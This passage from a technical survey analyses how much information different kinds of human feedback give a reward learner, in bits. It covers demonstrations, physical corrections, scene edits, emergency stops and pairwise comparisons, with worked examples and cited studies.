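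The gap between what the full policy and a single action reveal is even wider in the second proposition's world. With eight candidates, the policy carries 3 bits at any β above zero. A single observed action yields at most about 0.09 bits, near β = 0.7, and the gain falls to zero as the person's choices become either random or perfect. To tell θ = 7 from θ = 8 at β = 1, the learner would have to distinguish someone who errs once in about 1,100 choices from someone who errs once in about 3,000. The propositions prove that noise can carry information, but they don't show that a learner could extract much of it from a few demonstrations.

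Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a more general version of the result for unlimited data. They identify which changes to a reward function leave a given kind of data unchanged, and so can't be detected with any amount of that data. More changes preserve an optimal policy than preserve a Boltzmann policy, because an optimal policy shows only which actions are best, while the action frequencies in a Boltzmann policy also show by how much. Similarly, error-free comparisons show only the order of the trajectories, while the error rates of noisy comparisons also show how much their total rewards differ. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much information a data set of limited size contains, and note that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

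Chan and colleagues simulated the limited case, using sampled trajectories. They generated 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions and 6 bits of initial uncertainty. Simulated people with various biases produced trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner was given the type and strength of the bias and updated its beliefs exactly. With enough data, every type of bias except one revealed more than perfect rationality did in at least one setting. The exception was modelled on prospect theory, in which people feel gains and losses unequally. The advantage over rationality grew with longer trajectories. At 30 steps, a certain degree of optimism was the most informative, followed by misjudging how much one controls random events and by Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

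These comparisons use the best setting of each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the comparisons show that imperfect behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour, not that it usually is. The results also depend on the learner modelling the bias correctly, because treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than learning nothing from them.

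A small grid world shows where the extra information comes from. A person with good foresight detours around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A short-sighted person who looks five steps ahead goes for the smaller, nearer reward if it is worth anything, so only the short-sighted person's path depends on that reward's value.

The same thing happened in a simulation of a car merging between two slower cars while trying to keep up its speed. The learner had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Chan and colleagues report an information gain of 0.696 when the driver planned 3 steps ahead, 0.562 for 5 steps and 0.004 for 7. In each case the gain and the remaining uncertainty add up to ln 4, so these figures are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. In bits they are 1.00, 0.81 and 0.006, out of a possible 2.

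At the shorter horizons, drivers who put enough weight on speed left the road to overtake the car in front, and the others merged. At horizon 7, all four drivers merged in much the same way. The gains are very close to H(ξ*) for two behaviours, which is 1 bit if four equally likely weights split two and two, and 0.81 bits if they split one and three. Chan and colleagues don't report how the weights divided, but these splits would explain the gains.

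The driving result is weaker evidence than the result from the random worlds. The simulated drivers were deterministic, so the researchers had to make up a noise model for the learner, and they tested only one traffic situation. Here too, more information did not always lead to better performance. When the researchers used a different learning method, which returns a single estimate of the weights, the car drove best after learning from the driver with horizon 5, although the driver with horizon 3 had given more accurate weights.

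Some papers learn from imperfect demonstrators without assuming Boltzmann noise. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) studies bandit problems, in which a person repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. Someone who is still trying out the options reveals how much worse the others are than the best one, which someone who always picks the best does not. The paper derives how the accuracy of the learned rewards depends on the amount of exploration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that watching worse performers alongside an optimal one can considerably shrink the feasible reward region. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require an optimal performer. It assumes that each person's shortfall from optimal performance is known and turns it into a linear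 constraint on the reward. One of its guarantees requires only that the demonstrators together cover enough of the possible behaviour, even if none of them is close to optimal.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate. It may be easier to use the way people already change their behaviour when they teach. A teacher can start from a place where the best paths under the candidate rewards diverge, and a learner that expects this can draw stronger conclusions from the same path. Brown and Niekum built such a learner, which favours rewards under which a demonstration looks both optimal and well chosen. Given informative demonstrations in a simulated ball-sorting task, it needed fewer of them than a standard learner. H(ξ*) is therefore the limit for someone who does the task perfectly without trying to teach, and someone who is trying to teach can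 exceed it.

### The sum over everything the person could have done

Calculating any of these quantities, or just updating beliefs after a demonstration, requires the denominator of the Boltzmann rule:

Z(θ) = Σ exp(β · r(ξ)), summing over all ξ in Ξ.

This normalising sum measures how good the alternatives were. With four actions and fifty steps, it has about 10³⁰ terms, and the learner must recompute it for every θ it considers. The step-by-step model of demonstrations avoids this sum because its denominators cover only the actions available in one state. The learner must still work out the long-run value of those actions under each θ, which can also take a lot of computation.

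Some methods leave the sum out. Bıyık and colleagues write the belief after a demonstration as

p(θ | ξ_D) ∝ exp(β θ · φ(ξ_D)) · p(θ),

where the Boltzmann rule would also divide by Z(θ). Bayes' rule allows a learner to ignore factors that are the same for every θ, but Z(θ) generally isn't one of them. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, list the method of Bıyık and colleagues among those that don't explicitly account for the sum.

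Without Z(θ), the learner favours any θ that gives the demonstrated trajectory a high reward, even if that θ gives other trajectories a higher one. Suppose again that a person can reach a goal by going round a rug or across it, with β = ln 9 and two equally likely candidate reward functions. Under the first, reaching the goal is worth 1 and touching the rug is worth −2. Under the second, reaching the goal is worth 2 and touching the rug is worth 1. The person goes round the rug.

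- The full rule compares the two paths under each candidate. Going round is the better path under the first and the worse one under the second, so the learner becomes 91% sure of the first.
- Without Z(θ), only the reward of the demonstrated path counts. That is 1 under the first candidate and 2 under the second, so the learner becomes 90% sure of the second.

Both paths reach the goal, so the person's choice is no evidence of what the goal is worth. Under the shortened rule, it still counts as evidence of a high value, and the resulting estimate is that the person likes walking on the rug. More data makes this error worse. After a second identical demonstration, the first candidate has a probability of 99% under the full rule and 1% under the shortened rule. Constraining all weight vectors to the same length doesn't help, because the two here are already equally long.

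Dropping the sum is harmless when Z(θ) is the same for every θ. In the eight-route example, Z(θ) is always e^β + 7. Hoegerman and Losey show that Z(θ) is also constant for linear rewards with fixed-length weight vectors if the features of the available trajectories form a sphere centred on zero, but they consider this hard to arrange in practice. Features such as a robot's height above a table or the distance it travels are never negative, so they can't be centred on zero unless someone shifts them.

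In tests on three simulated robot tasks, each with 100 simulated people who gave three demonstrations, ignoring the sum Z(θ) produced the largest error in the learned weights on every task. A learner can estimate Z(θ) from randomly drawn trajectories, which works better for noisy people, or replace it with its largest term, which works better for accurate ones. Random draws tend to miss the best trajectory, which dominates the sum when β is high.

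The most accurate method tested avoids computing the sum. Each time the learner considers a new θ, it simulates a demonstration from a person with those weights and uses it in the calculation alongside the real ones. The normalising sums then appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio used to decide whether to accept the new θ, so they cancel. In a small test problem, this took 20% longer than estimating the sum or using its largest term.

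## How much a correction or an emergency stop can reveal

A correction responds to something the learner did. For example, a robot arm carries a cup across a table, a person pushes the arm lower, and the learner observes one force at one moment. As with a demonstration, the learner has to assume what else the person could have done. Researchers have made different assumptions, and the same push can provide very different numbers of bits depending on the assumption.

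### A push as one choice among many displacements

Most robots treat a push as a disturbance, so they give way and then return to the planned path. In 2017 Andrea Bajcsy and others proposed treating the push as evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues expressed this idea as a choice set. In this displacement model, the person picks one displacement Δq of the robot from all those they could have made at that moment.

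The learner turns this displacement into a whole path by spreading it along the planned path ξ_R. The new path is the closest one to ξ_R that keeps both ends in place and passes through the point the person pushed the robot to. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) explains that measuring closeness separately at each point would leave the rest of the path unchanged, so the robot would jump to the new point and back. The paper therefore uses a measure that ties each point to its neighbours. With the simplest such measure, the shift shrinks linearly towards both ends, so a 10 cm push halfway along the path moves it by 5 cm at the quarter mark.

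If the matrix A⁻¹ does the spreading, the likelihood is

P(Δq | θ) = exp(β · r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq′)),

where the sum runs over every available displacement Δq′. This has the same form as the likelihood of a demonstration, with a smaller choice set. The expected gain is at most log₂ N, where N is the number of displacements the learner can tell apart. Eight directions and four distances would make the limit 5 bits.

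Real pushes vary continuously, so noise determines how many are distinguishable. Losey and colleagues also assume that pushing costs effort, which they model as a penalty λ times the squared size of the change. Suppose that near the path, the reward rises by g for each centimetre of displacement in some direction. A displacement d then has a net benefit of gd − λd², and the best push is g/(2λ). If β multiplies the whole net benefit, a noisy-rational person's pushes follow a normal distribution around that value with variance 1/(2βλ). If the learner's belief about g is also normal, with standard deviation s, the expected gain is

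I = ½ log₂(1 + βs²/(2λ)).

The push yields 1 bit when βs²/(2λ) is 3 and 2 bits when it is 15. Beyond that, each quadrupling of β adds about one more bit, whereas a comparison yields at most one bit in total. If the person can push in three directions, the learner gets up to three such measurements at once, but they all describe how the reward changes near one part of one path.

### A push as an improvement

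Losey and colleagues need to update the reward while the person is still pushing, which leaves no time to sum over all displacements. They approximate the sum around the robot's own path, which leaves

P(ξ_H | θ) ≈ exp(r(ξ_H) − r(ξ_R) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²),

where ξ_H is the path after the push. The rejected displacements have dropped out, and the only part that depends on θ is the difference in reward between the new path and the old one. Each push then changes the estimated weights by a multiple of φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R), so a feature with a higher value on the new path gains weight.

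Other researchers assume from the start that the person chose between only two paths, the robot's path ξ_R and the corrected path ξ_H. Jeon and colleagues call this "improvement", and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* models all corrections this way. The likelihood is the same as for a comparison, and if the person makes no errors, the correction shows only that r(ξ_H) ≥ r(ξ_R).

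The limit of one bit on average applies to questions whose options are fixed before the person answers. It doesn't cover corrections, because the person supplies one of the options, and which one they supply depends on θ.

Suppose a robot can carry a cup at any of eight heights. The learner considers each equally likely to be the one the person prefers, and the reward falls with distance from the preferred height. The person makes no errors and moves the cup straight to that height. Under the displacement model, the learner identifies the preferred height and gains 3 bits. Under the improvement model, it rules out only the heights closer to the old position than to the new one.

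| Correction | Heights still possible | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 1 | 1–2 | 2.00 |
| From 4 to 2 or 3 | 1–3 | 1.42 |
| From 4 to 5 or 6 | 5–8 | 1.00 |
| From 4 to 7 or 8 | 6–8 | 1.42 |
| From 7 to 5 or 6 | 1–6 | 0.42 |
| From 7 to 8 | 8 | 3.00 |

A single inequality removes between a quarter and seven eighths of the candidates. The average gain over the eight possible preferences is 1.21 bits if the robot starts at height 4 and 0.90 bits if it starts at height 7, counting zero for the case where the cup is already at the right height. So the inequality can exceed the one-bit limit, but it provides less than half of the 3 bits available. The learner loses the rest by ignoring that the person chose this height when they could have moved the cup to any other.

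In return, the improvement model makes weaker assumptions about the person. Someone who prefers height 8 might start pushing from 4, get tired and stop at 6. A learner that takes 6 to be the best available height would wrongly rule out 8, while one that concludes only that 6 is better than 4 would keep 5 to 8 as possible preferred heights. The displacement model also allows for this if the learner knows how heavily effort is penalized. With a reward of minus the squared distance from the preferred height and λ = 1, the person stops exactly halfway, so the learner can infer a preference for 8 from a push from 4 to 6.

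### Using only the direction of a push

The improvement model fails when a person overshoots. Someone who prefers height 5 but pushes the cup from 4 to 7 makes things worse, and the inequality then rules out 5. Jin, Murphey and colleagues point out in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) that overshooting becomes more likely as the robot improves, because fewer pushes are small enough to help. In their simulated pendulum task, regret rose sharply after about 30 corrections for a method that used the size of each correction, but not when the corrections were 20% smaller.

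Their own method uses only the direction of the push and assumes that a small enough change in that direction would be an improvement. In the cup example, any upward push from height 4 leaves heights 5 to 8 as possibilities, even if it overshoots.

With several weights, the push gives a linear inequality whose boundary passes through the learner's current guess, because the robot's path is the best one under that guess and a small change to the path would barely affect the reward. The push raises the reward under weights on one side of the boundary and lowers it under weights on the other. The direction of the push sets the boundary's angle.

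If the learner acts on a guess in a corner of the feasible reward region, a push may remove almost none of it. Jin and colleagues therefore place the guess at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. With four weights, as in the pendulum task, a theorem they cite guarantees that any valid push then removes at least a quarter of the region, or 0.42 bits.

The guarantee holds only if the pushes point in the right direction. Jin and colleagues allow for noise by averaging several pushes before each update, but if the average is still wrong, the resulting inequality rules out the true weights.

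### Why corrections are local

In the rug world of Jeon and colleagues, a correction that bends the path away from the rug rules out the weights that make the rug or the dirt attractive, as a demonstration would. It provides no information about the goal, because every path the person could have produced by pushing the robot ends at the goal. A feature with the same value on all of these paths contributes the same factor to the numerator and every term of the denominator of the choice probability, so it cancels.

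Some of this locality comes from the learner's assumptions. The spreading rule keeps both ends of the path in place, so the learner can't take a push as evidence that the robot is heading for the wrong goal. Corrections also never compare paths with different starting points, which is one reason unlimited comparisons can constrain a reward more tightly than unlimited corrections.

A person correcting a robot may change features they didn't mean to change. For example, someone who pushes a cup towards the table may also pull it towards their own body, and the learner will treat both changes as intended. Losey and colleagues simulated a person with this tendency. When the robot updated every weight after each push, the person had to correct it at 5.24 time steps on average, partly to undo what it had wrongly learned. When it updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most, the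 average was 3.56. When the pushes were perfectly accurate, the two rules performed identically.

Updating one weight at a time makes another assumption about the choice set, that the person wanted to change only one feature. That assumption is wrong when someone deliberately changes two features with one push. Most methods also treat successive pushes as separate evidence, although people may use several pushes to make one change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes learning from the whole sequence.

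### Editing the scene instead of the motion

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses the same cancellation. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, takes a longer path and changes posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. The paper proposes that the robot instead repeat the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Every feature of the motion stays the same, so only the moved objects can explain the edit.

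Suppose a laptop and a cup stand side by side. The person wants the robot arm to avoid one of them, and the learner considers each equally likely. If the person would drag the arm away from both objects in either case, the drag provides no information about which one matters. If the person instead moves only the laptop, the learner gains one bit, which is enough to identify the object. Moving objects can also express preferences that pushing the arm can't, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop.

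Ngui and colleagues tested the ambiguous case with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup that it could ignore. The feedback consisted of traces, which are sequences of states that run from bad to good. When the traces showed the arm moving away, none of their models learned that the laptop was the problem, and all of them marked the area around both objects as bad. When the laptop moved instead, the model that described each object by its position relative to the robot's hand came close to the truth. Two models that had to learn these relations marked too wide an area as bad, and the baseline, an earlier method, never linked the problem to the laptop.

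The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet run a user study, so the experiment shows what scene edits can reveal when people make them carefully. Even careful edits would leave some ambiguity. Moving the laptop changes its distance from both the arm and the cup, and an edit doesn't by itself show how much the person would sacrifice to keep the arm away from the laptop. Ngui and colleagues suggest measuring this trade-off by having people move an object to the point where the motion is barely acceptable, but they haven't tested the idea.

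### What a lack of correction reveals

People usually correct a robot only when something bothers them. In Losey and colleagues' experiments, for instance, simulated people intervene when the robot strays more than a set distance from the path they want. If the robot knows this, it can also learn from not being corrected.

Suppose the person intervenes only when the cup is at least two heights away from where they want it. If the robot carries it at height 4 and the person does nothing, the preferred height must be 3, 4 or 5, and the learner gains 1.42 bits. This assumes the person is always watching. If they watch only half the time and the learner accounts for this, the same lack of correction provides just 0.09 bits. A learner that wrongly assumed constant attention would put far too much probability on those three heights.

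In the displacement model, doing nothing means choosing a displacement of zero. The likelihood of this choice is proportional to exp(−βg²/(4λ)), which is highest for weights θ under which a push would hardly change the reward. If pushing takes a lot of effort, this exponential is close to 1 for every plausible θ, so the lack of a correction reveals little about the reward when the robot is hard to move. The approximation used by Losey and colleagues discards this evidence, because it assigns the same likelihood to every θ when the new path equals the old one, leaving the estimated weights unchanged.

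### Emergency stops

With an emergency stop, the person's options are usually clearer. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the person either lets the robot continue along ξ_R or stops it, and a stopped robot stays where it is for the remaining time. The learner's plan determines both options in advance, so the one-bit limit applies. As with a comparison, the learner gains much less information when it is already fairly sure what the person will choose.

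Ghosal and colleagues instead let the person choose when to stop the robot. The person sees the planned trajectory and picks a time t from 0 to T, with probability

P(t | θ) = exp(β · r(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ₀:ₖ)),

where ξ₀:ₜ is the part of the trajectory up to time t, and the sum runs over every k from 0 to T. The limit is now log₂(T + 1), or 5 bits for T = 31. Few plans come close to it. If a path crosses a rug and then reaches a goal, an error-free person stops the robot before the rug or lets it finish, so the stop provides at most one bit. A random choice among equally good stopping times adds nothing. A stop can provide several bits only if the path passes many things whose value is uncertain.

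The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a 20-step path crosses a rug at steps 8, 9 and 10 and reaches a goal worth 1 at step 20. The learner considers it equally likely that each step on the rug is worth −1 or +1, and β is 1. A startled person presses the button slightly late, at step 8.

- If the episode ends when the robot stops, as Ghosal and colleagues assume, the learner considers it about 4 times as likely that the person dislikes the rug as that they like it.
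- If the robot stays where it stopped, it spends 13 steps on the rug instead of 3. The learner concludes that the person likes the rug, with odds of about 60,000 to 1.

In the second case, the learner assumes the person wanted the robot to stay on the rug. The error comes entirely from how the learner translates the stop into a trajectory.

Stops are also local, but in a different way from corrections. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that a stop constrains only the weights of features that occur along the planned trajectory. A stop just before the rug provides some information about the goal, because the person gives up the goal to avoid the rug. But it shows only that the combined reward of the rug and the goal is negative. Either a strong dislike of the rug or a mild dislike combined with no interest in the goal would explain the stop.

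A person who can both correct and stop the robot reveals something about the reward function by choosing one over the other. Jeon and colleagues simulated this choice in a grid with lava and a goal. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so the simulated person usually switched the robot off. A learner that took the rejected corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the robot instead of stopping it, which showed that reaching the goal mattered to them, information that corrections alone can't provide.

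The learner that took into account the simulated people's choice between stopping and correcting had lower regret in new environments, and its advantage grew as they chose more carefully. When they chose at random, a learner that assumed they chose carefully had higher regret than one that ignored the choice. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend dropping that assumption for people who choose poorly between feedback types.

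## Why comparisons can overtake demonstrations as noise grows

Someone who demonstrates very noisily picks almost at random from everything they could have done, and most of those options may be poor evidence of what they want. A comparison limits the person to two options, and the learner can choose two that are good evidence. Ghosal and colleagues give this explanation for why, to their surprise, comparisons became more informative than demonstrations in simulation when people were noisy enough, even with the same β for both. The learner can choose where a demonstration starts but can't control which options the person has from there.

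### A few extreme options and many cautious ones

Ghosal and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The person cares about exactly one of N features and wants it either high or low, so θ has 2N possible values, all equally likely. Each feature has one extreme option in each direction and K cautious ones.

With N = 2, the features could be the speed and height at which a robot carries a cup. The rewards below are one possible setting:

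- An extreme option, such as moving very fast, is worth 2 to someone who wants speed and −2 to someone who wants the robot to be slow.
- A cautious option, such as moving slightly fast, is worth 1 or −1 to the same two people.
- Any option that changes only the feature the person doesn't care about is worth 0.5.

With K = 10 there are 44 options, and only four are extreme. At β = 1, someone who wants speed demonstrates the very fast motion 10% of the time and one of the ten slightly fast motions 36% of the time. In another 49% of cases, they demonstrate a motion that changes only the height.

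An extreme demonstration is good evidence. If the person moves the cup very fast, the learner's probability that they want speed rises from 25% to 68%, a gain of 0.72 bits. A slightly fast motion raises it only to 43%, a gain of 0.23 bits. Since 14% of demonstrations are extreme, the expected gain is

0.145 × 0.72 + 0.855 × 0.23 = 0.30 bits.

The learner could instead ask the person to choose between very fast and very slow. If they care about speed, they pick the better option 98% of the time, and if they care about height, they choose at random. The answer has 1 bit of entropy, and the person's noise accounts for ½ × 0.13 + ½ × 1 = 0.565 bits of it, so the learner gains 0.435 bits. This is more than the demonstration provides, even though the answer is random half the time.

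| β | Demonstrations that are extreme | Gain from a demonstration (bits) | Gain from very fast vs very slow (bits) | Gain from the best pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 81% | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| → ∞ | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Ghosal and colleagues consider only pairs of opposite extremes of one feature, such as very fast and very slow. They point out that this gives a lower bound on how informative the best comparison is, which is enough to prove that comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. But it underestimates the β at which demonstrations become more informative. From about β = 1 upwards, asking whether the person prefers very fast or very high reveals more. Someone who wants the robot to be slow would choose very high, because that is worth 0.5 to them and very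 fast is worth −2. All four kinds of people have a preference, so the answer can provide almost a full bit. The demonstration becomes more informative than the comparison of very fast with very slow at about β = 1.4, but more informative than the best comparison only at about β = 2.0.

### How N and K affect the ranking

The cautious options make noisy demonstrations uninformative. Without them (K = 0), a demonstration yields 0.26 bits at β = 0.5 and 0.72 bits at β = 1, more than the best pair in both cases. With K = 100, a demonstration yields only 0.57 bits even at β = 2, while the best pair yields 0.83. The cautious options don't affect the best pair's yield because the learner leaves them out of that pair.

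Having more features (a larger N) favours demonstrations. The learner doesn't know which feature matters, so as N grows it is more likely to ask for a comparison on an irrelevant feature, which the person answers at random. A demonstrator can choose the relevant feature. Demonstrations overtake the best comparison at about β = 2.0 with two features and at about β = 1.4 with ten.

When N = 1, the learner knows which feature matters and needs to learn only its direction. Ghosal and colleagues note that comparisons then reveal more than demonstrations at every β, as long as there are cautious options. A demonstration is stronger evidence of the direction when the person chooses an extreme option than when they choose a cautious one, while a comparison between the two extremes always gives the stronger evidence. At β = 0.5 and K = 10, the comparison yields 0.47 bits and the demonstration 0.20.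 As β → ∞, people stop choosing cautious options and both gains approach the one bit the learner is missing.

### A general rule for very noisy people

The model shows that a reversal is possible, but not how common it is. Ghosal and colleagues don't derive a general condition, but expanding the information gain for small β gives one.

Let r_θ(c) be the reward of option c under θ, and let M be the number of options. When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so

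P(c | θ) ≈ (1/M) · [1 + β(r_θ(c) − r̄_θ)],

where r̄_θ is the average reward of all M options under θ. The learner's forecast P(c) is the average of this probability over its belief about θ. Now define

u_θ(c) = r_θ(c) − E[r(c)],

the difference between an option's reward under θ and the reward that the learner expects it to have. Subtracting the forecast from the person's choice probability gives

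P(c | θ) − P(c) ≈ (β/M) · [u_θ(c) − ū_θ],

where ū_θ is the average of u_θ(c) over the options.

The expected information gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(c | θ) and P(c), averaged over θ. For two nearly equal distributions, the divergence is approximately

½ Σ [P(c | θ) − P(c)]² / P(c).

Huang and Zheng (2012), in *Linear Information Coupling Problems*, use the same second-order expansion to turn problems about communication channels into linear algebra. Here P(c) is close to 1/M, and substituting the difference gives

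I ≈ (β²/2) · E_θ[Var_c(u_θ(c))] nats.

The variance is taken over uniformly chosen options, and dividing the result by ln 2 converts it to bits. Rewards the learner already knows don't contribute, because u_θ contains only the uncertain part.

For a comparison, the variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference. If Δ is the reward gap between the two trajectories, the rule becomes

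I ≈ (β²/8) · Var_θ(Δ) nats.

This is 0.18 × β² × Var_θ(Δ) bits, which matches the earlier approximation for two equally likely candidates that disagree about which trajectory is better.

When choices are very noisy, the information from a demonstration depends on how much the uncertain rewards vary across everything the person could do. The information from a comparison depends only on the reward gap between two options, which the learner can choose. In the cup example, a demonstration yields about 0.50β² bits, and the choice between very fast and very slow yields about 1.44β² bits. These estimates are within 5% of the exact values at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, they give 0.13 and 0.36 bits, which are both too high, but the comparison is still more informative.

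The rule also covers other values of N in that model. With ten cautious options and the same rewards, the very fast or very slow comparison reveals at least 2.6 times as much as a demonstration in the high-noise limit, however many features there are. Adding features makes demonstrations overtake comparisons earlier but can't eliminate the reversal. Removing the cautious options does eliminate it. With K = 0 and N = 2, the demonstration reveals 3% more than the comparison even in the high-noise limit.

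The derivation treats a demonstration as one choice among whole trajectories. Modeling it as a series of step-by-step choices gives the same total if the world is deterministic, every state has the same number of actions, and the person expects their own later actions to be noisy. The variances at successive steps then add up to the variance across whole trajectories.

### Worth almost two random comparisons

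The variance of a set of numbers is also a sum of squared differences between pairs. Writing the rule in terms of pairs gives

I(demonstration) ≈ [2(M − 1)/M] × the average of I(comparison) over all pairs.

A very noisy demonstration with many options is therefore worth almost two comparisons of random pairs. Comparisons overtake demonstrations only if the best pair is at least about twice as informative as the average pair. In the cup example, it is 5.6 times as informative. If the learner draws pairs at random, comparisons are unlikely to overtake demonstrations, however noisy the people are.

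Market researchers have a similar result for surveys in which people choose between products. Manna and Das (2015), in *Optimal two-level designs for partial profile choice experiments*, analyse questions whose options are equally attractive, so people choose each with the same probability, as they do when β is close to zero. The information from a question with m options is the sum of the contributions from all its pairs, divided by m². They measure information about the effects of product attributes with a matrix rather than in bits, but the same pairwise sum appears.

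Manna and Das also calculate the largest possible total information per survey question when people are very noisy and every product attribute has two levels. This maximum is the same for any even number of products, so showing people four or eight instead of two doesn't raise it. It is smaller for an odd number, for example by a ninth with three products, because an odd number can't split evenly between two levels.

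### When comparisons win, tie or lose

When only one weight is unknown, comparing the best pair of options reveals at least as much as a demonstration in the high-noise limit. The uncertain part of each option's reward is the weight's deviation from its expected value times a single feature, so the options can be placed on a line by their feature values. The variance of points on a line is at most a quarter of the squared distance between the outermost two, which is the variance of those two alone. A demonstration therefore reveals at most as much as a comparison of the outermost two options, and it reveals equally much only if half of the options lie at each end.

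With several weights, the options are points in a space of d features. If the learner is equally uncertain in every direction, a demonstration's value depends on the mean squared distance of the points from their centre, while the best comparison uses the two points furthest apart. Call that largest distance D. A geometric theorem from 1901 guarantees that all the points fit inside a ball with a squared radius of at most

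D² · d / [2(d + 1)].

The mean squared distance from the centre can't exceed this value, and so

I(demonstration) / I(best comparison) ≤ 2d/(d + 1).

The limit is 1 for one weight, 1.33 for two and 1.5 for three, and it approaches 2 as the number of weights grows. If the learner is more uncertain about some weights than others, rescaling the features gives the same limit.

The eight-route example reaches this limit. Any two routes differ by the same amount, so no pair is more informative than the average, and the eight points form a regular simplex, the seven-dimensional equivalent of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron. The ratio is 2 × 7/8 = 1.75, so a demonstration reveals more than a comparison even as β approaches zero. As people become more accurate, the value of a demonstration also grows faster than that of a comparison, so comparisons don't overtake demonstrations at any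 noise level in this example.

When choices are very noisy, a comparison can be more informative than a demonstration by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose a person walks a path of ten steps, choosing grass or paving for each. A step on paving is worth 0, and the learner doesn't know whether a step on grass is worth 1 or −1. Most paths mix the two surfaces and differ little in total reward, but an all-grass path differs from an all-paving path by 10 points. In the high-noise limit, comparing those two paths yields ten times as much information as a demonstration, or a hundred times as much with 100 steps. At β = 0.1, the ten-step comparison yields 0.16 bits and the demonstration 0.018.

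| Available options | Demonstration's gain ÷ best comparison's gain, as β → 0 |
|---|---|
| Eight equally different routes | 1.75 |
| Every combination of several two-level features | 1 |
| Cup example, N = 2 and K = 10 | 0.35 |
| Ten steps on grass or paving | 0.10 |

Most real tasks probably resemble the last two rows more than the first. A person controlling a robot for many steps can produce far more mediocre trajectories than ones that are extreme in any respect, so a random trajectory is usually close to the average. The learner still has to find an extreme pair to show the person. If it can only choose pairs from a few recorded trajectories, the best available pair may be no better than a random one.

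### Random slips and error-free answers

The reversal also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Under the Boltzmann rule, a noisy person is only slightly more likely to choose the best option than the second best, so the person will usually choose a cautious option when there are many of them.

Alternatively, people may usually know what they want but sometimes slip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which people follow the Boltzmann rule in 90% of cases and choose completely at random in the rest. If random slips were the only mistakes, comparisons wouldn't overtake demonstrations in the cup example. A demonstration from someone who deliberately picks the best option half the time and chooses at random otherwise would provide 0.85 bits, while the best comparison would provide 0.19. If they chose deliberately only 10% of the time,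 the figures would be 0.10 and 0.007 bits.

Having many options helps the demonstration here, because a slip can land on any of the 44 and seldom lands on a particular extreme one. An extreme demonstration is therefore probably deliberate. In a comparison, half of all slips land on the better option. More noise doesn't favour comparisons by itself, but it does when noisy people drift towards options that are nearly as good as the best one and much less informative.

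Comparisons can also overtake demonstrations without any noise, as the amount of feedback grows. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares the regions of reward functions that remain feasible after error-free feedback. With five queries of each type in a small grid world, demonstrations left the smallest region and emergency stops the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Perfect demonstrations show only that the best behaviour beats the alternatives, while comparisons can also rank two mediocre trajectories. This doesn't conflict with the results for noisy people, which measure the value of the next answer rather than the limit of what a feedback type can reveal.

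### When demonstrations and comparisons have different β

So far, demonstrations and comparisons have had the same β, but there is little reason to expect people to be equally noisy in both. Steering a robot arm takes skill that choosing between two recordings may not require. Ghosal and colleagues add that some biases affect only one type of feedback. For example, someone who misjudges how the robot will respond to the controls gives worse demonstrations, but that error doesn't affect their comparisons of finished trajectories.

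Write β_D for demonstrations and β_C for comparisons. In the high-noise limit, each gain is proportional to the square of its own β, so the best comparison wins when

(β_C / β_D)² > I(demonstration) / I(best comparison),

with the right-hand side calculated at equal β, as in the table of options above. The right-hand side is always below 2. If β_C is at least 1.42 times β_D, the best comparison therefore wins in this limit whatever the options are. In the eight-route example, 1.33 times is enough. In the cup example, comparisons can be noisier than demonstrations and still win, provided that β_C is more than 0.59 times β_D.

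Away from the limit, the crossover in the cup example moves as follows:

| β_C ÷ β_D | Demonstrations beat the best pair when β_D is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (at every noise level) |
| 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| Error-free comparisons | 2.3 |

Making comparisons less reliable lowers the crossover quickly, and at half the β of demonstrations, comparisons never reveal more than demonstrations do. Making them more reliable raises it only a little, because a comparison provides at most one bit, while a demonstration provides more than one bit above about β_D = 2.3. An easier comparison interface is therefore most useful when demonstrations are poor, and can't help much when a demonstration already provides more than one bit.

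Ghosal and colleagues used a much larger difference in one simulated setting, with β set to 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. At those values, a demonstration in the cup example would yield about 0.005 bits and the best comparison almost a full bit.

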